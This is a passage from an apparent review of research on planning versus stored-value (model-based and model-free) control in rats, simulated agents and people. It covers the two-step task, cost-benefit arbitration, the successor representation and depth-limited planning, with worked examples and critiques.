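Another experiment suggests that stimulus-driven and goal-directed processes work together within a single action. Rats learned to alternate between two actions, the first earning one food and the second earning another. After the rats had stopped responding, the experimenters gave them the first food for free. The rats resumed the second action, which had usually followed that food, rather than the first, which had earned it. They did so even when the experimenters had devalued the free food, so the food was acting as a cue. But they performed the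 second action less vigorously when the experimenters devalued the food it would earn.

This account is hard to test because nobody can directly see where a rat's sequences begin and end. If the rat evaluates the food as the outcome of the whole sequence, devaluation should stop it from starting. If the food belongs to a step inside the sequence, Balleine and Dezfouli argue, devaluation has no effect. Without an independent way to find the boundaries, the account could explain either result. They do report that habitual rats become more sensitive to devaluation as a test without food goes on, and suggest that the sequence is breaking up. Keramati and colleagues' rule predicts the same change, but because the rat gives up less by thinking as the test continues. Both accounts also predict that habits should be faster than deliberate actions. Balleine and Dezfouli find further support for sequences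 in the two-step task, which researchers have given to both people and rats.

### A simulated forager

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested programs on a problem that animals face. A forager feeding in one patch finds less and less food there and must decide when to leave for another. According to the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, the best time to leave is when the patch's current rate of reward falls to the average rate over the whole cycle of feeding and travel.

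In the simulation, the reward in a patch started near 30 per step and fell by about 1% with each step. If the patches are *x* squares apart and the agent stays for *n* steps, its average reward is

total reward from *n* steps / (x + n)

This is highest at about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and at about 40 steps when they are 9 squares apart, because a longer journey makes it worth staying longer.

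Fonseca and colleagues trained DreamerV2, a model-based agent, and two model-free agents, PPO and R2D2, for 1.5 million steps each. DreamerV2 stayed in each patch for close to the best time at all four distances tested, though usually a little too long, as many animals do. PPO stayed much too long and wandered between patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the tests.

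They attribute DreamerV2's success to its ability to predict. The comparison cannot establish this, because the agents differ in many other ways and nobody tuned their settings for the task. Each learning curve averages only three training runs. R2D2's failure may reflect poor settings, since Rainbow improved greatly on Atari when researchers adapted it to a small budget.

The study did not test any animals, and similar behaviour in an agent and an animal is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. DreamerV2 simulates futures while training its policy but not when it acts, so it did not simulate the next patch when deciding to leave the current one. If someone devalued the food after training, DreamerV2 would behave as before until it had retrained its policy. An animal could also follow Charnov's rule without a model, by remembering its average rate of reward and leaving when the current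 rate drops below that average.

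## Experiments on people

Long training often fails to turn people's actions into habits, so researchers have mostly used the two-step task to test whether people plan or rely on stored values. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. It works like a long series of small devaluation tests. The chance of winning money from each option keeps changing, and each choice shows how the person has used the latest result.

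### A reward after a rare transition

On each trial, the person first chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of paying out. These four chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, but the chances of reaching each screen from each symbol stay fixed.

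Suppose a person chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, picks an option there and wins. If all the estimated values were 0.5 before the trial and the learning rate is 0.2, the value of the winning option rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Someone who plans works out the value of each symbol from the best option on the screens it leads to:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

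The planner therefore switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to blue. Someone who relies on stored values credits A with the win. If the reward counts in full towards the first choice, the value of A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, so this person chooses A again. After a win that follows a common transition, both methods favour the same symbol, so only rare transitions clearly distinguish them.

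Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found signs of both methods. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, as stored values predict, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. The first pattern appeared in 14 of the 17 people and the second in 10. To measure the balance, Daw and colleagues assumed that people blend two values for each symbol:

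value used = *w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × stored value

The median *w* was 0.39. In the example, that gives A a value of 0.57 and B 0.53, so the person would still lean towards A, but less than someone who used only stored values. The blend also explained the choices better than either method alone. The fit holds *w* constant, so it does not show whether a person mixes the two values on every trial or alternates between them.

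Researchers had linked activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to the errors that drive model-free learning. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that this activity also reflected values computed by planning, more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. They concluded that the results challenge the idea of a separate model-free learner, which was part of the 2005 model of competing controllers.

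### Why planning earned nothing

In the two-step task, planning takes effort but brings almost no extra money. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated agents with 11 values of *w*, from no planning to full planning, and varied how fast the agents learned and how randomly they chose. Across the whole range, agents that planned more did not earn more. Akam, Costa and Dayan had already reached the same conclusion by comparing the best-tuned model-free and model-based agents.

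Kool and colleagues identified five reasons:

- The options pay similar amounts. With chances between 25% and 75%, two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average.
- The chances change so slowly that stored values can keep up.
- Rare transitions send the planner to the wrong screen 30% of the time.
- With two options on each screen, both screens usually have a fairly good one, so it matters less which screen the person reaches.
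- Each result is either a win or nothing, so a single result reveals little about an option's value.

For example, if the best option wins 60% of the time on one screen and 50% on the other, choosing the right symbol raises the chance of winning only from 53% to 57%. Fixing any one of the five problems made little difference, but fixing all of them made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong.

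In the redesigned task, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. Each planet has a single payoff, which changes quickly between −4 and +5 points. Suppose a person flies a ship from the first pair to the purple planet and earns 5 points. If the next trial offers the second pair, a planner knows to take the ship that flies to the purple planet. A model-free learner's stored values for the second pair have not changed, because the points were earned with a different ship.

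Kool and colleagues analysed data from 197 people on the original task and 184 on the new one. The predicted rewards in the table come from a straight line fitted to each group's results.

| Result | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight on planning (*w*) | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between *w* and reward | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial with no planning | 0.52 | 0.58 |
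| Predicted reward per trial with full planning | 0.525 | 1.25 |

People planned more in the task that rewarded planning, but Kool and colleagues note that another feature of the new task, such as the possibility of losing points, could have caused this. The evidence for planning also depends on the fitted model. If the other pair of ships appeared after a reward, people returned to the same planet less often than even a purely model-free simulation predicted. Kool and colleagues suggest that people had partly forgotten what they learned about ships they had not seen recently.

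### Raising the stakes

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) tested whether people weigh the benefits of planning. In both tasks, the experimenters multiplied the rewards by five on randomly chosen trials and announced the stakes before each choice. The figures below come from an analysis that let every part of the fitted model change with the stakes, so that other changes in behaviour would not be mistaken for extra planning.

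| Task | People | Median *w*, low stakes | Median *w*, high stakes | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 98 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.32 (p = 0.002) |
| Original task | 100 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.05 (p = 0.63) |

The effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, so 0.32 is modest. Higher stakes increased planning only in the new task, where planning earned people more money. In the original task, the median level of planning rose but the average change was close to zero. People in the original task had still noticed the stakes, because they chose less randomly when more money was available, as people did in the new task.

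Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose that people learn how much reward each kind of control brings in a given task and subtract a penalty for the effort of planning. They argue that the 2005 model, which compares the uncertainty of the two systems' estimates, cannot explain the effect of stakes, because multiplying a reward does not make either estimate more accurate. They have similar doubts about the rule of Keramati and colleagues, which weighs the gain from thinking against the reward lost in the meantime. But that rule seems able to explain the effect, because on a high-stakes trial the possible gain is five times as large, while the average reward per second, which determines how much reward is lost by thinking, stays the same.

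Other experiments described in the 2018 review support the idea that planning uses limited mental resources. In a study by Otto and colleagues, people showed almost no sign of planning on trials of the two-step task in which they also had to remember two numbers. The review also reports that people relied more on stored values when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, and that children show virtually no planning in the task.

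*Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2018) tested whether people plan less when a problem is harder. It compared trials that required one choice of spaceship with trials that required two choices in a row. Both kinds of trial led to the same planets and the same payoffs. The 98 people in the first experiment relied more on stored values when they had to plan through the extra step.

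In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) found that people tended to plan more when they had more options. The 24 participants made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens, whose cash values changed on every trial. The second choice had either two or four options, and the transitions had probabilities of either 90% and 10% or 50% each. Kim and colleagues had expected the extra options to overwhelm planning, but participants fell back on stored values only when there were four options and the transition probabilities were 50% each.

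Kool and colleagues made planning harder by adding a step, without changing what people could win. Kim and colleagues added options instead, which may also have made careful choice more worthwhile. When an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, a model gives little help in reaching a particular one, so there is less reason to make the extra effort of planning.

People may also learn from experience how much planning a situation requires. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this with another two-stage task and concluded that "environmental demand guides the arbitration" between model-based and model-free control.

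### Planning with the wrong model

A person who plans with a mistaken model of the task can appear to be using stored values. Suppose someone believes that the two symbols sometimes swap destinations. She chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen and wins. She infers that A now leads to blue, so she chooses A again to return there. She planned this choice, but the standard analysis would count it as evidence of model-free control. A group in which some people held this belief would appear to use a mixture of methods.

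Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that this general kind of confusion explains much of the apparent model-free behaviour. They came to the idea by accident, as they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. In an experiment about habits, rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither method could explain. The researchers decided that people had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a physical reason for the rare transitions, with magic carpets in one version and spaceships in another. The signs of model-free learning disappeared. Simulations and new analyses of older data then showed that planners with wrong models can look like people who use a mixture of both methods, and that many participants do misunderstand the task.

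The story experiments were small, with 21 people in the carpet version and 24 in the spaceship version, according to a 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare. A story is also not enough by itself to make people rely mainly on planning. In 2016, Kool and colleagues used spaceships and trained people extensively on where the ships went, yet the median weight on planning in the original task was only 0.27, and one of their two statistical tests favoured a purely model-free account. Explaining why rare transitions happen may have made the difference in the story experiments.

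The redesigned task addresses this objection better because it has no rare transitions to misunderstand. In that task, a blend of planning and stored values still fitted people's choices better than either alone. However, a planner who forgot which ships went to which planet could also look partly model-free. The effect of remembering numbers is also ambiguous, because the distraction might make people stop planning or plan badly.

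Recent results vary too much to support a general claim that people mainly plan. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports an average *w* of 0.63. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no evidence of model-based planning in its version of the task, even among healthy people, although all groups chose better than chance.

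The opposite error is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that small changes to the task's design can make a purely model-free agent produce the pattern that researchers take as the sign of planning.

### Are there really two systems?

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, object to treating model-based and model-free control as two basic parts of the mind. Planning that goes wrong can look model-free, as Balleine and Dezfouli also pointed out for rats. A simple rule that uses only short-term memory, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, can look model-free too.

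The two kinds of control may also share some processes. Both must judge how much a reward is worth, such as a slice of apple to a hungry person, and both need a rule for turning values into choices. A drug or distraction that lowers *w* may have affected memory, attention or knowledge of the transitions, and the change in *w* does not show which.

A model can help a person learn stored values. After a reward, the person can use knowledge of the task to work out which earlier choice led to it and raise that choice's stored value. In simulations, *Human subjects exploit a cognitive map for credit assignment* found that model-free agents earned more when a model guided their learning this way.

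Collins and Cockburn also warn against equating model-free control with habit. People who do well on other tests of goal-directed behaviour tend to plan more in the two-step task and similar tasks, but researchers have had much more trouble linking habits to model-free control. This fits the evidence from mice that repetition alone can build a habit. Collins and Cockburn still consider the distinction between model-free and model-based control useful for describing how an algorithm makes decisions, but they object to assuming that each algorithm corresponds to a separate system in the brain.

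### Storing predictions of future states

A person can adjust to some changes at once without searching through future steps. Peter Dayan proposed a method for this in 1993 called the successor representation. For each state *s*, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state *s*′ in future, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = expected sum of γᵗ over all times *t* at which the agent is in *s*′, starting from *s*

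The value of a state is then the sum of these expected visits multiplied by the reward in each state:

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′)

The agent can learn M by trial and error, much as Q-learning learns values. After each step, it moves its predictions for the state it left towards a target, which is one visit to that state plus γ times its current predictions for the state it reached.

Suppose room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10, while room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $1. With γ = 0.9, M(1, 5) is 0.9² = 0.81, so room 1 is worth $8.10. Room 2 is worth $0.81. An experimenter then makes one of two changes. The person discovers the change by starting from rooms 3 and 4, without returning to rooms 1 and 2, and then chooses between rooms 1 and 2.

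| Change | Stored values | Successor representation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms 5 and 6 swap rewards | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Rooms 3 and 4 swap exits | Room 1 | Room 1 | Room 2 |

Room 2 is the right choice after either change. The successor representation works for the new rewards because it multiplies the old predictions by the new reward amounts. It fails when the exits change because it still predicts that room 1 leads to room 5.

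Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran a test of this kind on people in 2017. People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which neither pure planning nor stored values alone would predict. They still adjusted partly to changed transitions, so the successor representation cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may have planned when they chose, or updated their predictions earlier by simulating experience in the pause between the two stages. Kool and colleagues' 2018 review describes how such simulation could train stored values during rest or sleep, as in Dyna.

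This possibility complicates the earlier evidence for planning. An animal that stops pressing a lever after the food becomes unattractive may be using a successor representation rather than planning, since only the reward has changed. The two-step task has the same limitation. Its transitions stay fixed while its rewards drift, so stored predictions of where each symbol leads would produce much the same first choices as planning. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* applies a combination of successor representation and model-free learning to this task.

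The method is also hard to classify under the usual definitions. Collins and Cockburn describe it as model-free learning applied to a special description of the state. But a full table of M has an entry for every pair of states, and storing separate predictions for each action takes as much memory as a full transition model. Under the theorists' memory limit, that version would not count as model-free.

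### Planning a few steps, then relying on stored values

A chess player can think three moves ahead and then judge the position from experience. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, call this "plan-until-habit". TD-MPC2 uses the same arrangement, and each further step of planning makes the estimate depend less on stored values. If stored values have a standard deviation of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the predicted rewards are certain, the standard deviation of a plan's estimated value is 8.1 after two steps and 7.3 after three.

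Sezener and colleagues' model applies a rule like Keramati and colleagues' to each further step of thinking. It extends the plan that could gain most from another step, and stops when no gain would be worth the time. A plan that seems much worse than the current best is seldom worth extending, because more information is unlikely to make it the best.

The model was tested on a grid of 49 squares with the goal in one corner. An agent with no experience searched almost equally in all directions. After sampling ten journeys from every square, it searched mostly towards the goal, because its stored values indicated which directions were promising. The model also reproduces the shift from planning to habit with training. In the model, the result of every action is certain, so it would need changes to handle tasks like the two-step task.

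People seem to shorten their plans when time is short. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues found in 2016 that people combined a few steps of planning with stored values, and that they planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure. In Sezener and colleagues' model, this happens because the search stops earlier when time is more valuable.

Response times can also help researchers detect planning. After a rare transition, someone who expected the other screen may take longer to make the second choice. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) found that estimates of planning based only on choices were unstable when they retested the same people. Including response times and more trials made the estimates much more reliable. The instability is a problem for studies that compare individuals using *w* from a single short session.

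Board games let researchers study longer plans. In Four-in-a-Row, players take turns placing pieces, each trying to line up four of their own. Researchers fit a search program to a player's moves and estimate how many moves ahead the player looked. With this method, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found in 2023 that players searched more deeply as they gained expertise. Practice can therefore deepen planning as well as form habits, perhaps because a game keeps presenting new positions where stored responses are not enough.

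The 2025 lesion study used the same game with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They searched less deeply and tended to overlook relevant information. In the study's two-step task, 30 such patients did about as well as 19 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people. Because choices in that task affect outcomes at most two steps ahead, it can easily miss a difficulty with longer plans.
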